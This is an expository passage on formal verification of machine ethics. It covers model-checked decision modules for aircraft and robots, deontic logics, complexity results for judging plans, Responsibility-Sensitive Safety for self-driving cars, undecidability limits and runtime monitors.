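Landing in the field with people is the worst option because it has a violation at level 5. The other two plans tie at level 4, but only the power lines plan has a violation at level 3, so the aircraft lands on the road.

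The team varied the inputs in three ways, listed in Dennis's slides. In one search, the plans were anonymous and AJPF tried every combination of violated principles. Another search fixed the plans and varied which were available, which produced the earlier result about landing on an empty road. The third fixed the plans and varied whether each one worked. The 2016 paper states the overall result as a proof that the agent executes, "to the best of its beliefs, the most ethical available plan".

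The earlier paper gives the formulas for a search of the last kind. An unknown aircraft approaches head-on, and ETHAN turns right, as the rules require, but the intruder is still on a collision course. The planner then offers three plans. Turning left breaks the rule about turning right (2). Returning to base risks hitting an aircraft (4). An emergency landing risks hitting an aircraft (4), hitting objects on the ground (3) and breaching the 500-foot rule (2). For each principle, the team proved that if the chosen plan violates it, every other untried plan violates something at least as serious.

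These formulas do not guarantee that the agent picks the best plan. If turning left fails and the agent opts for the emergency landing, all the formulas still hold, because returning to base also has a violation at level 4. Yet returning to base is the better plan by ETHAN's own ordering. Dennis and colleagues note that further formulas of the same sort can establish that the agent always picks the best plan.

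Another scenario in the paper shows why it matters which kind of property one proves. An aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. It can turn left into the runway lights, turn right towards a member of staff, or continue towards a crewed aircraft. In the text of the paper, hitting the crewed aircraft has the worst rank, 4, and damaging the uncrewed aircraft has the mildest, 1. The program listing has these numbers the other way round. Under the paper's definition, the aircraft would then continue straight ahead, but the paper reports that it turns left, so the listing presumably contains a slip. A proof that the agent follows its ranking would succeed with either set of numbers. To catch the mistake, one would have to check a property that names the outcome, such as "the aircraft never continues towards a crewed aircraft if it can turn left."

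### The consequence engine

ETHAN relies on a planner to identify what each plan would violate. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) studied a module that uses a simulator's predictions instead. This "consequence engine" came from a small wheeled robot, whose Python program mixed ethical scoring with ordinary control. To verify the engine, the team rewrote it as a separate agent that AJPF could run.

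The engine filters the robot's available actions as follows:

1. It simulates every action and records what would happen to each type of actor, here humans and robots.
2. It gives each outcome a severity score, such as 0 for safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for falling into a hole.
3. It adds up the scores for the actor with the highest priority, the human, and keeps only the actions with the lowest total.
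4. It repeats this for the next actor, the robot, using only the actions that remain.

If several actions survive, the robot's ordinary selection method takes the one that leads closest to its goal. Suppose that a human is walking towards a hole and the robot has four options:

| Action | Human | Robot | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Falls into the hole (10) | Safe (0) | Removed at the human stage |
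| Drive to the goal | Falls into the hole (10) | Safe (0) | Removed at the human stage |
| Block the human by crossing the hole | Collision (4) | Falls into the hole (10) | Removed at the robot stage |
| Block the human by the safe route | Collision (4) | Collision (4) | Selected |

The engine compares outcomes for the robot only among actions that are equally good for the human, so it first eliminates the two actions that are safest for the robot. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that such a strict priority is sometimes wrong. For instance, the engine cannot let the robot come slightly too close to a person to avoid being destroyed.

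To check the engine in isolation, the team gave it four abstract actions without any meaning. Each could have any selection of four outcomes: human in the hole, robot in the hole, human in a collision and robot in a collision. Each outcome is either present or absent, so an action has 2⁴ = 16 possible descriptions. Four actions therefore have 16⁴ = 65,536 combinations, and AJPF explored them all. The main property it proved was this:

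```
always: if the engine selects action 1
        and predicts that action 1 leaves the human in the hole,
        then it predicts the same for actions 2, 3 and 4
```

The engine selects an action that ends with the human in the hole only if it predicts that every alternative ends that way too. A similar property covers the robot. If the selected action puts the robot in the hole, every alternative either does the same or harms the human.

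Some of the 65,536 combinations may be physically impossible, which would only mean that the proof covers more cases than it needs to. A more important gap is that each outcome can appear only once per action. The search therefore never compares an action that leaves one human in the hole with an action that leaves two there, although the engine adds up scores partly to reduce the number of people harmed.

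### A proved rescue and a likely fall

The team also put the engine in a simulated five-by-five grid with a hole in the centre. A robot and two humans start along one side. At each step the robot can move in a straight line to any square, and each human has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

AJPF proved that the robot always reaches its goal. It could not prove that the humans never fall into the hole, because they sometimes do. The team therefore proved a conditional property, which Dennis states in the slides: if the robot has a safe route to a human whenever it believes that human is in danger, that human never falls into the hole. They then exported the model to PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, which calculated that the first human never falls and the second falls with probability 0.71875.

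Both results are true because the second human falls only when the condition fails. At the start nobody is in danger, so the engine has no ethical reason to prefer one safe move over another, and the robot moves to the safe square nearest its goal in the far corner. The hole then lies between the robot and the second human. If that human walks up to the edge, the robot can't reach them in a straight line without falling in first, so it has no safe path and the proved property doesn't apply.

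The engine never breaks its own rule in this scenario, but it simulates only one action at a time, so it can't detect that a harmless move now will leave it with only bad options later. Dennis and colleagues list this as a limitation. They also point out that the result would have been different if the robot had chosen at random among equally good squares. Which human was at risk was determined by a navigation detail that nobody had thought of as an ethical choice.

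Physical trials of the original engine had failed in another way. Winfield (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, describes experiments with e-pucks, small mobile robots, in which other e-pucks played the humans and headed straight for a virtual hole. The ethical robot could save one by driving towards it, which made it swerve to avoid a collision. With one "human" to save, it succeeded every time. The team then added a second and timed the runs so that the robot would notice both at about the same moment. The results of 33 runs are set beside the PRISM calculation here:

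| Outcome | Grid world, calculated | Physical robots, 33 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Both humans safe | 28% | 3 runs (9%) |
| One falls | 72% | 16 runs (48%) |
| Both fall | Never | 14 runs (42%) |

In the 14 worst runs, the robot had enough time to save one of the two. It started towards one, noticed the other, turned, and lost so much time that it reached neither. Winfield (2025) explains that the engine could change the robot's decision every half second.

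The grid world could hardly have revealed this problem, since a robot that can cross the grid in one step loses no time by changing direction. The property from the isolated check would not rule out the problem either, because it concerns a single decision, and at each half second either rescue may be among the least bad actions. A robot could satisfy the property at every step while going back and forth until both humans had fallen. A rule that made the robot stick with a rescue once it had started might well have helped, but Winfield's team decided not to program any rule for choosing between the two rescues. They thought ethicists should choose such a rule, and they wanted to see what the robot would do in a balanced dilemma.

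### A governor for a humanoid robot

Rewriting the engine for AJPF had also left a gap between the program the team verified and the one on the robot. Bremner and colleagues tried to narrow it in 2019 with the governor based on Asimov's laws. They wrote the decision module as a BDI agent in Python and automatically translated its rules into a form that AJPF could check. AJPF still checks a model of the Python code, and they recommend building a model checker that runs Python directly.

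The module compares tasks two at a time, first by how far each would keep the human from danger, then by how close it would bring the robot to a place a human has ordered it to go, and then by how far it would keep the robot from danger. If both tasks are good enough on one test, the module treats them as equal and moves on to the next. If they are still tied after all three, it chooses the task with the shorter walk or the longer wait at the meeting point, depending on whether the human is close to danger.

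For the search, the team replaced all the distances with abstract results: the first task is better, the second is better, or neither is. With two tasks, AJPF proved each of three properties, one for each law, in 1,192 states and less than a minute. With three tasks, the team stopped the search after a week.

The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of tasks. Two tasks can compare in three ways on each of the three laws and in two ways on the tie-breaker, so a rough count gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 combinations. Three tasks form three pairs, which gives 54³ = 157,464 combinations, not counting the stages of reasoning the module goes through for each.

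The team also had trouble proving that the module always selects some task. This property matters because the other three all begin with "if the module selects this task", so a module that never selected anything would satisfy them. AJPF quickly found a counterexample. The unrestricted inputs included circular ones, in which task 1 beats task 2, task 2 beats task 3 and task 3 beats task 1. No task is best there, so the module selects none.

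Real distances can't be circular in this way, so the team assumed that the comparisons are consistent and supported this assumption with an informal proof. That ruled out the counterexample and shrank the search. AJPF then proved all the properties for three tasks, with 1,708,076 states and about three days for each.

The proof covers how the module combines the comparisons, but not how the program calculates them from distances. The inequalities in the paper's printed definition of the comparisons are reversed, so a task that leaves the human nearer to danger counts as better. The robots behaved sensibly, so the mistake is probably only in the printed version. But the same mistake in the code would not have affected the proof, because the search never used any distances.

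The team also tested the governor on a NAO humanoid robot in a 3 by 2.5 metre arena, with a second NAO playing the human. Object A was dangerous and object B was safe.

| Experiment | Situation | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Its own goal was A | Went to B instead |
| Obedience | The human ordered it to A | Went to A |
| Rescue | The human was walking to A | Intercepted the human, then went to B |
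| Rescue and obedience | The human was walking to A and had ordered the robot there | Intercepted the human, then went to A |
| Rescue with tie-breaking rules | The human was walking to A | Intercepted the human closer to A, where it had more time to wait |

In the rescue experiments, the robot misjudged its travel time and sometimes arrived from the side instead of ahead of the human. It still succeeded because it replanned about once a second, and it also walked twice as fast as the human. The paper reports one demonstration of each experiment and describes it as representative of several. These demonstrations show the laws overriding one another in the intended order, but they provide no success rate to compare with Winfield's 33 runs.

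### Proofs across changing contexts

All these modules apply one fixed ranking within a given situation, but people's priorities at home change with the time of day and with what they are doing. Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, built Juno to handle such changes. A Juno agent has a default set of values and a list of context specifications, each with a condition, such as "it is night", and an update to the values. In their smart home example, being able to see normally has a value of 10, but at night it has a value of 0 and being awake has a value of −1.

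In each cycle the agent receives new facts, returns to its default values and applies the updates for every context that now holds. It then queries an ethical reasoner for the permissible actions and carries one out. Several contexts can hold at once, so the designers require that no two overlapping contexts give the same item different values. Otherwise the result would depend on the order of the updates.

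The team tried two ethical theories. The Utilitarian agent permits only the actions with the highest total utility. The Kantian agent forbids using people merely as a means, so anyone the means affect must also benefit from one of the action's goals. The two agents differ when noisy children are disturbing a parent. The Utilitarian agent switches on the games console to keep the children quiet, whether the parent wants to watch television or wrap Christmas presents. The Kantian agent switches it on only if the parent wants to wrap presents, because the children benefit from those.

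For both agents, AJPF proved that whenever the agent believes there is a fire, it eventually attempts to evacuate the house. The search covered every combination of contexts and every sequence of changes between them, so the result holds even if, for example, the fire starts at night while a parent is wrapping presents. A homeowner who changed the values could run the proof again, and if the new values prevented an evacuation, AJPF would return a situation in which this happened.

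The choice of ethical theory still matters a great deal. The smart home that refused to evacuate also ran on Juno, but used the principle of double effect. Even the Kantian result relies on more than Kant's principle, which only rules out actions and can't prefer an evacuation to another permissible action. In the tests, the team used the Utilitarian reasoner to choose among the actions the Kantian one allowed. The property also sets no deadline. An agent that took an hour to raise the alarm would satisfy "eventually", whereas a SLEEC rule could require a response within a minute.

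### What the search costs and what it leaves out

Dennis and colleagues left open how well the method would scale when they published the first aircraft results. The published figures suggest that it scales badly:

| Search | States | Time for each property |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft and intruder, three plans | 54 | 21 to 25 seconds |
| Governor, two tasks | 1,192 | 43 to 52 seconds |
| Governor, three tasks, any inputs | Unknown | Stopped after a week |
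| Governor, three tasks, consistent inputs | 1,708,076 | 64 to 76 hours |

Verification is slow partly because AJPF runs the program itself, which takes longer than searching a simplified model. Running the program normally has the advantage of checking the real code, but Bremner and colleagues concede that they didn't get this benefit, because AJPF was running a translation of their Python.

Faster computers would not help for long, because the number of combinations grows rapidly with the number of tasks. Bremner and colleagues argue that three tasks are enough because the planner adds three, but in the rescue experiment the module compared five, namely the two objects and three meeting points. Five tasks form ten pairs, which gives 54¹⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10¹⁷, if the inputs are unrestricted. For the three laws, at least, checking two tasks is enough. The module selects a task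 only if it beats every other task, so any violation would already appear in a comparison of two. If that comparison is right, a short argument on paper extends the result to any number of tasks.

Looking further ahead also takes much more computation. An engine with four actions at each step has 4³ = 64 possible sequences over three steps. If each sequence could have any of the same four outcomes, an isolated check would have to cover 2²⁵⁶ combinations instead of 65,536. Engineers would need to assume a good deal about which outcomes can occur together, or use a method that doesn't check every case individually.

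Even with an unlimited search, the module's choices would depend on the information it is given. In the earlier aircraft paper, the researchers hand-wrote stand-in planners for each scenario, and these produced the marks on each plan. The governor's simulator assumes that humans walk straight towards an object and don't know which objects are dangerous. A real person might stop to tie a shoelace, or might know about the danger and be on the way to deal with it. The module would then choose correctly among wrong predictions. The experiments did not test this, because the "human" was a robot programmed to walk to its object and stop only if the other robot came too close.

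## Theorems about decision frameworks, and their limits

Researchers have to rerun a model checker whenever the program changes. They can avoid some of this work by proving theorems about the decision framework that the program implements. Such a theorem applies to every program that follows the framework's rules, however many plans the program compares. It may show that the rules never contradict each other, agree with some ethical theory, or always leave the machine at least one permitted action. It may also show that the rules prevent a particular harm as long as everyone else behaves in a certain way.

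### Rules that do not contradict each other

The fence example showed that standard deontic logic can turn a sensible set of rules into a contradiction. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) presents LogiKEy, a method for trying out ethical and legal rules in different deontic logics.

LogiKEy defines each logic inside higher-order logic, which is expressive enough to describe possible worlds and their properties. A statement becomes a function that returns true or false for each world, and an obligation becomes a condition on those functions. Isabelle/HOL, an existing program for building and checking proofs in higher-order logic, can then search for proofs and counterexamples, so a new logic doesn't need a new theorem prover.

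One of these logics is Åqvist's system E, which ranks possible worlds from better to worse. In system E, q is obligatory given p if q holds in all the best worlds where p holds. The definition takes about 30 lines in Isabelle. Benzmüller and colleagues also proved on paper that the translation is faithful, meaning that a formula is valid in system E exactly when its translation is valid in higher-order logic. They warn that such paper proofs can't guarantee that the code is free of bugs.

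They compare the logics on an example from European data protection law. A company must process personal data lawfully. If it has processed data unlawfully, it must erase them. A separate agreement with the customer obliges it to keep any data it has processed lawfully. Now suppose that the company has processed Peter's data unlawfully. Standard deontic logic gives this:

```
1. O(lawful)                     the main duty
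2. O(if lawful, do not erase)    the agreement
3. O(do not erase)               from 1 and 2
4. O(erase)                      because the processing was unlawful
```

Lines 3 and 4 contradict each other. Isabelle found the contradiction within milliseconds and also derived an obligation to kill Mary, who has nothing to do with the case. The same rules are consistent in system E, where Isabelle found a counterexample to that obligation.

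A module that used system E would still get the wrong answer from a consistent set of rules if its query left out the fact that the company had processed Peter's data unlawfully. In the best worlds overall, the company processed the data lawfully and kept them, so by the definitions of system E the unconditional obligation is still to keep them. The duty to erase them follows only when the query includes the unlawful processing as a condition.

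Consistent rules can also be incomplete. Dyoub and Lisi describe a care robot that must decide what to do when a patient refuses medicine. It accepts the refusal if the risk is low, tries again later if the risk is medium, and tries again at once if the risk is high. Their structural check found no gaps, loops or redundant rules. But when they compared the rules with a reference model they had discussed with medical experts, they found the robot ignored the long-term consequences of missing the medicine. It would accept a refusal that did no immediate harm even if the consequences would be disastrous in a year. After they added the missing rule, one of the two test cases still failed, because the experts wanted a confidence above 0.7 in trying again later and the repaired rules gave 0.64.

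### Checking a philosophical argument

LogiKEy can also test whether an ethical principle follows from its supposed premises. David Fuenmayor and Benzmüller did this for the philosopher Alan Gewirth's Principle of Generic Consistency, which holds that everyone who acts for a purpose has a right to freedom and well-being. In outline, Gewirth argues as follows:

1. I act for some purpose, so I regard that purpose as good.
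2. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose at all.
3. My freedom and well-being are therefore necessary goods for me.
4. I therefore have a right to them, which others should not interfere with.
5. The same reasoning applies to every agent, so every agent has this right.

Isabelle verified a detailed version of the derivation, and its automated provers helped to find and fix some minor problems in Gewirth's argument.

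Philosophers have disputed this argument for decades, and the verified proof won't end the dispute. A sceptic might ask how "I need this" can imply "others must not interfere with it". In the formal version, this step uses axioms that Fuenmayor and Benzmüller added about goodness and about freedom and well-being. The proof shows that anyone who accepts the axioms must accept the conclusion. Sceptics can still reject an axiom, and the formal version lists all of them.

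### Harm as a means to an end

Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and Selmer Bringsjord took a different machine-checked approach in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017). They formalised the principle that the smart home used, which among other things forbids harm as a means to a good end. The principle depends on intentions as well as outcomes, so it needs a logic that can express what an agent believes, intends and ought to do, as well as how events unfold over time. They used one called the deontic cognitive event calculus. With an automated prover, they derived the familiar verdicts that one may divert the runaway trolley but may not push somebody in front of it. As with the smart home, these verdicts depend on how the cases are described.

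Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, object to how Govindarajulu and Bringsjord define a means in plans with several actions, because the definition doesn't consider that a combination of actions can be a cause. Suppose that a robot switches on a lamp and lights a candle so that it can see an object. Either one alone would light the room, so we have to remove both to find out that the robot needed the light as a means to seeing the object.

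Removing every contribution doesn't always work either. If a plan includes pressing a toggle switch twice, removing both presses leaves the lamp in the same final state, but removing one changes it. Lindner and colleagues therefore count something as a means if removing it from *some* selection of the plan's actions would stop the plan from achieving its goal. This handles both examples, but the number of possible selections grows from about a million for 20 actions to about a trillion for 40.

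### How hard it is to judge a plan

Lindner and colleagues worked out the computational complexity of deciding whether a complete plan is permissible under each of six ethical principles.

| Principle | A plan is permissible if... | Difficulty of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | none of its actions is bad in itself | Polynomial time |
| Do no harm | it ends with no harm that skipping some of its actions would have avoided | co-NP-complete |
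| Do no instrumental harm | no harm is a means to its goal | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | it meets five conditions, including the one on instrumental harm | co-NP-complete |
| Asimov's first law | it ends with no harm that some other plan would have avoided | PSPACE-complete |
| Utilitarianism | no reachable outcome has a higher total utility | PSPACE-complete |

"Polynomial time" means the work grows fairly slowly with the size of the problem. For deontology, the program reads the plan once and looks for forbidden actions.

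The co-NP-complete principles are harder to check because they involve selections of actions. To show that a plan is impermissible, it is enough to name one harm and the actions whose removal would have prevented it. But finding such a combination, or establishing that none exists, may require a long search. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for these problems, and one exists only if P equals NP, which is an open question.

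PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, though possibly in an enormous amount of time. Judging a plan by utilitarianism is in PSPACE because the program has to compare the plan with every alternative. The proof turns any planning puzzle into an ethical question. It adds a button that produces one unit of utility, and a second button that produces another unit but works only once the puzzle is solved. Under utilitarianism, pressing the first button alone is permissible only if the puzzle has no solution. So a program that can judge whether pressing one button is ethical can also tell whether any planning puzzle is solvable.

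These results concern the worst case as problems grow. The trolley problem has only two outcomes, so any of the six checks would take almost no time. The results also apply only to particular definitions, in which each harm is a fact that is either true or false at the end of the plan. Deontology is quick to check because somebody has already decided which actions are bad in themselves, so the speed of the check is a poor reason to adopt it.

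A similar difference affects systems that rank plans by priority, as the emergency aircraft does. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) lets designers write values in temporal logic and arrange them in levels. In one example, a hospital robot delivering blood finds somebody blocking its way. It can ask the person to move, which causes a delay, or sound an air horn, which is annoying, and dangerous near an operating theatre. Its highest value is to do nothing dangerous, and the next is to annoy nobody. A setting places prompt delivery below both values on ordinary deliveries, so the robot asks, and between them on urgent ones, so it uses the horn except near the theatre.

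Grandi and colleagues proved that comparing two given plans takes polynomial time, while deciding whether any better plan exists is PSPACE-complete. It is therefore practical to verify that a plan is the most ethical of three produced by a planner, but much harder to prove that no better plan exists.

### When every option is forbidden

Under Lindner and colleagues' version of Asimov's first law, the trolley problem has no permissible plan, because pulling the lever kills one person who would otherwise have lived and doing nothing lets five die. Grandi and colleagues call a situation a moral conflict if no plan of any length satisfies all of an agent's values, and they proved that detecting one is also PSPACE-complete. Some conflicts arise only from certain starting situations, while others arise from any start, either because of what the robot's actions can do or because the values are logically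 incompatible. Designers could at least look for the second kind before deployment.

*Formalisation and Evaluation of Properties for Consequentialist Machine Ethics* (Limarga, Song and colleagues, 2024) treats an ethical principle as a filter that takes a set of plans and returns the permissible ones. It tests five principles against 15 properties, eight based on writings in ethics and seven on social choice theory, which studies voting rules and other ways of choosing. Of the five, only utilitarianism always permits at least one plan, because even among terrible plans one must be the least bad.

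Their running example is a robot in a burning building. If it evacuates the employees first, the fire damages the building. If it puts out the fire first, employees get injured. The designers count injury and damage equally as harms. The five principles then disagree:

- "No new harm" permits plans that evacuate first, because nobody is injured yet.
- "Remove harm" permits plans that extinguish first, because the fire is already burning.
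- "Harm avoidance", which combines the two, permits nothing, because each harm is avoidable but no plan avoids both.
- Utilitarianism permits whichever plans score highest, so the answer depends on how the designers weigh injuries against damage.
- What the paper calls hedonism permits only plans that leave things better than they were. If the score is the number of uninjured employees, it permits nothing, not even a complete evacuation, because everyone was uninjured to begin with.

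The three harm-based principles also lack a property called Aizerman, which requires that removing forbidden plans from the list never makes another forbidden plan permissible. In the fire example, harm avoidance forbids the plans that extinguish first. If those plans are removed, every remaining plan leaves the building damaged, so the damage counts as unavoidable and evacuating first becomes permissible. A planner that considers fewer options can therefore get its plan approved more easily. Anyone who proves that a module obeys harm avoidance should also check how its list of plans is generated.

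Properties like these are useful for checking that a formula matches the theory it is named after. For example, Limarga and colleagues' formalization of utilitarianism satisfies the three properties that they take to distinguish utilitarianism in the philosophical literature. They concede that they have not proved that only utilitarianism has these properties, so a quite different principle might have them too.

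Returning no plan may not be a fault. Limarga and colleagues point out that in a real dilemma, perhaps no plan is permissible. But a robot in a burning building will still do something if its ethical module returns an empty list, even if it only stands still. If a framework can return no plan, designers need a separate rule for what the machine does in that case.

### A safe distance, if other drivers behave

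No framework can guarantee that a self-driving car will never be in a collision, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can't stop other cars from driving into it. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) therefore aim for the weaker guarantee that the car will never cause a collision. Their framework, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), comes from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. It gives a mathematical interpretation of the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others.

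The simplest rule is not to hit anyone from behind. RSS defines a safe distance between two cars travelling in the same direction:

```
d = v_r·ρ + a·ρ²/2 + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)
```

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate at up to *a* during that time, then brakes at b_min or harder. The front car never brakes harder than b_max. If the formula gives a negative number, the safe distance is zero.

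The formula describes the worst case, in which the front car suddenly brakes as hard as the rules allow. The rear car speeds up until it responds, then brakes as gently as the rules allow, and must still stop in time. Suppose both cars are doing 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 s, acceleration of up to 2 m/s² and front braking of up to 8 m/s². The rear car reaches 21 m/s before it starts to brake.

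| Part of the distance | Rear car brakes at 4 m/s² | Rear car brakes at 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Travel during the response, at 20 m/s | 10 m | 10 m |
| Extra travel from accelerating | 0.25 m | 0.25 m |
| Rear car's braking distance from 21 m/s | 55.125 m | 73.5 m |
| Minus the front car's braking distance | −25 m | −25 m |
| Safe distance | about 40.4 m | about 58.8 m |

Assuming slightly gentler braking adds more than 18 metres to the gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to help set these numbers, because they determine what drivers may assume about each other. The most cautious assumption is that the front car can stop instantly. If the rear car brakes at 4 m/s², the gap would then be about 65.4 metres, and they argue that treating every car ahead as stationary would make normal traffic impossible.

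The theorem is that a car which responds properly never hits the car in front, provided the front car does not reverse or brake harder than b_max. Once the gap becomes unsafe, a proper response means accelerating at no more than *a* during the response time, then braking at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again. A stopped car may not set off while the gap is unsafe.

The proof is by induction over the journey. When the gap stops being safe, it is exactly d, which is enough for the rear car to stop in the worst case. The cars therefore do not collide before the gap is safe again or the rear car has stopped. If the rear car has stopped, it waits for a safe gap before moving. Either way, the next stretch of the journey starts from a safe gap, and the same argument applies.

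Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend this to sideways movement and prove that if every car on a multi-lane road follows the rules, no cars collide. Part of the proof is that the rules never conflict on such a road, so a car can work out the limit on its acceleration for each neighbour separately and then obey the strictest. The rules could conflict if RSS also required a car to speed up when somebody approached fast from behind, because the car might then have to accelerate for one neighbour and brake for another. Conflicts do appear where roads with different shapes meet, so junctions and roundabouts need further definitions based on right of way.

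In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) later checked the basic theorem by machine using KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. Their proof relies on an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that no permitted combination of control and motion can break. The invariant is that if both cars braked now, the rear one at b_min and the front one at b_max, the rear car would stop behind the front car. The proof covers every acceleration that the rules allow, so it applies to any controller that stays within them. Strauss and Mitsch used this to derive specific controllers and compile them to Python while preserving the proof. They also treated cars driving towards each other, where both have to brake, but their proofs cover only motion along the lane, not lane changes.

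*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) adds a deontic layer to RSS. It interprets the rules as an obligation not to drive aggressively and a permission to drive assertively, and it leaves out the equations of motion so that its conclusions don't depend on them. With the rules in this form, researchers can ask what else they imply.

All these guarantees depend on how others behave. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the safe distance in the first example is five metres too short, and the rear car can hit the front car without breaking any rule. Under RSS, the rear car would not be responsible, which matters to a court but does not protect the people in the front car.

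### What no verifier can decide

The planning problems above may take a very long time, but a computer would eventually finish them. There is no such guarantee for programs in general. In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics* (2014), Englert, Siebert and Ziegler construct an admittedly artificial trolley case in which one of two choices is clearly better, but no algorithm can always work out which. The case relies on the halting problem: Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will ever finish.

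It is easy to see how this affects ethics. Suppose that somebody had a verifier that could always tell whether a program will ever perform some forbidden action. Take any program P, and write a new program Q:

```
run P in isolation, ignoring its output
then perform the forbidden action
```

No verifier can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program will ever perform a forbidden action. Suppose one could. For any program P that only computes and takes no actions, we could write a program Q that runs P and then performs the forbidden action. Q performs the action exactly if P finishes, so the verifier could solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Rice's theorem generalises this result to every property of what programs compute, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. "Never chooses to harm a person" is such a property if we treat the choices as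 a program's output.

A verifier is sound if it never approves a false property, and complete if it always settles whether the property holds. Rice's theorem rules out a verifier that is both for all programs, but it still allows proofs about particular programs, as the previous section's results show. Designers can therefore write the decision module in a restricted form for which a verifier can always settle whether a property holds, and keep the rest of the machine separate. AJPF could try every input to the consequence engine because the engine was isolated in this way.

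The same reply works for logics. Higher-order logic is undecidable, so no procedure can settle every question in it, but system E is decidable. Benzmüller and colleagues report that undecidability often causes little trouble in practice, partly because Isabelle passes easier questions to specialised tools. But Isabelle's model finders failed in a student's experiments with another logic, which deals with agency and time, because that logic needs infinite models and the tools search only for finite ones.

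This seems a good reply for the decision module. It is weaker when a machine has to judge somebody else's software, for example when a household robot receives a program from a stranger. The robot could refuse every program it can't verify, which would be sound but would also reject many harmless programs. And a decidable question may still take too much computation to answer, as with the three-task governor.

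### Formal Raising: a program and a proposal

Many current AI systems are neither small nor written in a restricted form. Drechsler and Plump propose to bring formal properties into the training of such systems. They have built one part of this proposal, the priority program described earlier. Their larger idea, Formal Raising, starts from Turing's 1950 suggestion that people might build a childlike machine and educate it. A recent proposal called model raising would similarly teach language models values from the start of training instead of adding them at the end. Drechsler and Plump would add explicit ethical properties to such training. A checker could label situations as good or bad examples, contribute to the training objective or remove bad actions before the system takes them. Cases that the rules leave undecided could serve as harder training examples.

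So far, the paper contains a comparison program and some worked examples, but no trained model, experiment or theorem about the program. It is easy to prove, though, that any finite list of actions contains at least one that no other action beats. The program orders actions by the first place where two of them differ, much as a dictionary orders words, and such an ordering can't contain a cycle. The robot governor needed an extra assumption to rule out cycles. Actions may tie, and Drechsler and Plump sensibly have the program report ties instead of picking a winner arbitrarily.

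This theorem would not carry over to a model trained on the program's verdicts. Drechsler and Plump observe that training can strongly discourage a behaviour and still leave some probability that it occurs. They also consider it unrealistic to verify the inner workings of arbitrary language models with current techniques. A guarantee would require running the checker, with correct labels, on every proposed action before the system acts. That is close to the "post-hoc governor" that they hope to improve on. Formal properties might still produce better training data, but testing this would require training a model.

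## What a monitor can check while the system runs

A checker that runs alongside a system, as Drechsler and Plump's would have to, works from the trace of what has happened so far, but some specifications depend on what happens later.

### Satisfied, violated or undecided

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart adapted temporal logic to unfinished traces by adding a third truth value (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2021, *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems*). A specification is satisfied if every possible continuation of the trace would satisfy it, violated if none would, and undecided otherwise.

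Before the system starts, software translates the formula into a finite set of states, each representing what the rest of the trace must do to satisfy the formula. For each state, the software checks whether any continuation would satisfy the formula and whether any would violate it, then assigns the matching verdict. During operation, the monitor only moves between states as events arrive and reports the current verdict.

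The smart home from earlier sections gives some examples:

| Specification | Can the verdict become "satisfied"? | Can it become "violated"? |
|---|---|---|
| The house tests its alarm at least once | Yes, at the first test | No |
| The house never unlocks the door for a stranger | No | Yes, the first time it does |
| Every fire is eventually followed by evacuation | No | No |
| Every fire is followed by evacuation within 60 seconds | No | Yes, when a deadline passes |

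The monitor for the third formula needs only two states, depending on whether there has been a fire with no evacuation since. From either state, the house could still evacuate after every fire, or it could have a fire and never evacuate after it. Specifications like this are not monitorable, because the monitor always reports "undecided", even if the house has been burning for an hour.

A model checker can determine whether the same property holds. AJPF proved it for two Juno agents because their model is finite, so the search can examine every loop in which an agent might never evacuate.

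Adding a deadline makes the property monitorable. The monitor now has to store the deadline for the earliest fire that the house has not yet responded to:

| Time | Event | Stored deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | Fire | 14:01:00 | Undecided |
| 14:00:40 | Evacuation | None | Undecided |
| 15:30:00 | Fire | 15:31:00 | Undecided |
| 15:30:20 | Fire in another room | 15:31:00 | Undecided |
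| 15:31:00 | The clock passes the deadline | 15:31:00 | Violated |
| 15:31:15 | Evacuation | – | Violated |

The prompt evacuation at 14:00:40 doesn't change the verdict to "satisfied", because there may be another fire, and the late evacuation at 15:31:15 doesn't undo the violation. The monitor also needs its own clock. If it updated only when the house acted, it would report the violation 15 seconds late, or not at all if the house never acted again.

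### What the trace has to contain

Ethical requirements differ a good deal in how much a monitor must observe to check them:

| Type of requirement | Example | What the trace must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Single events | A robot shares health data only after recording the patient's consent | Each consent and each transfer, with the patient's identity |
| Deadlines | A robot calls for help within four minutes of a fall | Falls, calls and the time |
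| Comparisons across people | A bank approves loans for two groups at similar rates | Many decisions, each applicant's group, and sometimes what happened later |
| Counterfactuals and intentions | A robot lets somebody fall only if every alternative was as bad | The rejected options, their predicted results and the robot's goals |

Even the simplest checks concern records. A monitor can confirm that a consent form exists, but not that the patient understood it.

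Counterfactuals are harder to check because the outward trace contains only what happened. If a robot drives past somebody who then falls into a hole, its movements alone don't show whether it could have reached them. The consequence engine described earlier predicts the result of every available action. A monitor that received those predictions could check each choice against them, though it would be relying on the engine's forecasts.

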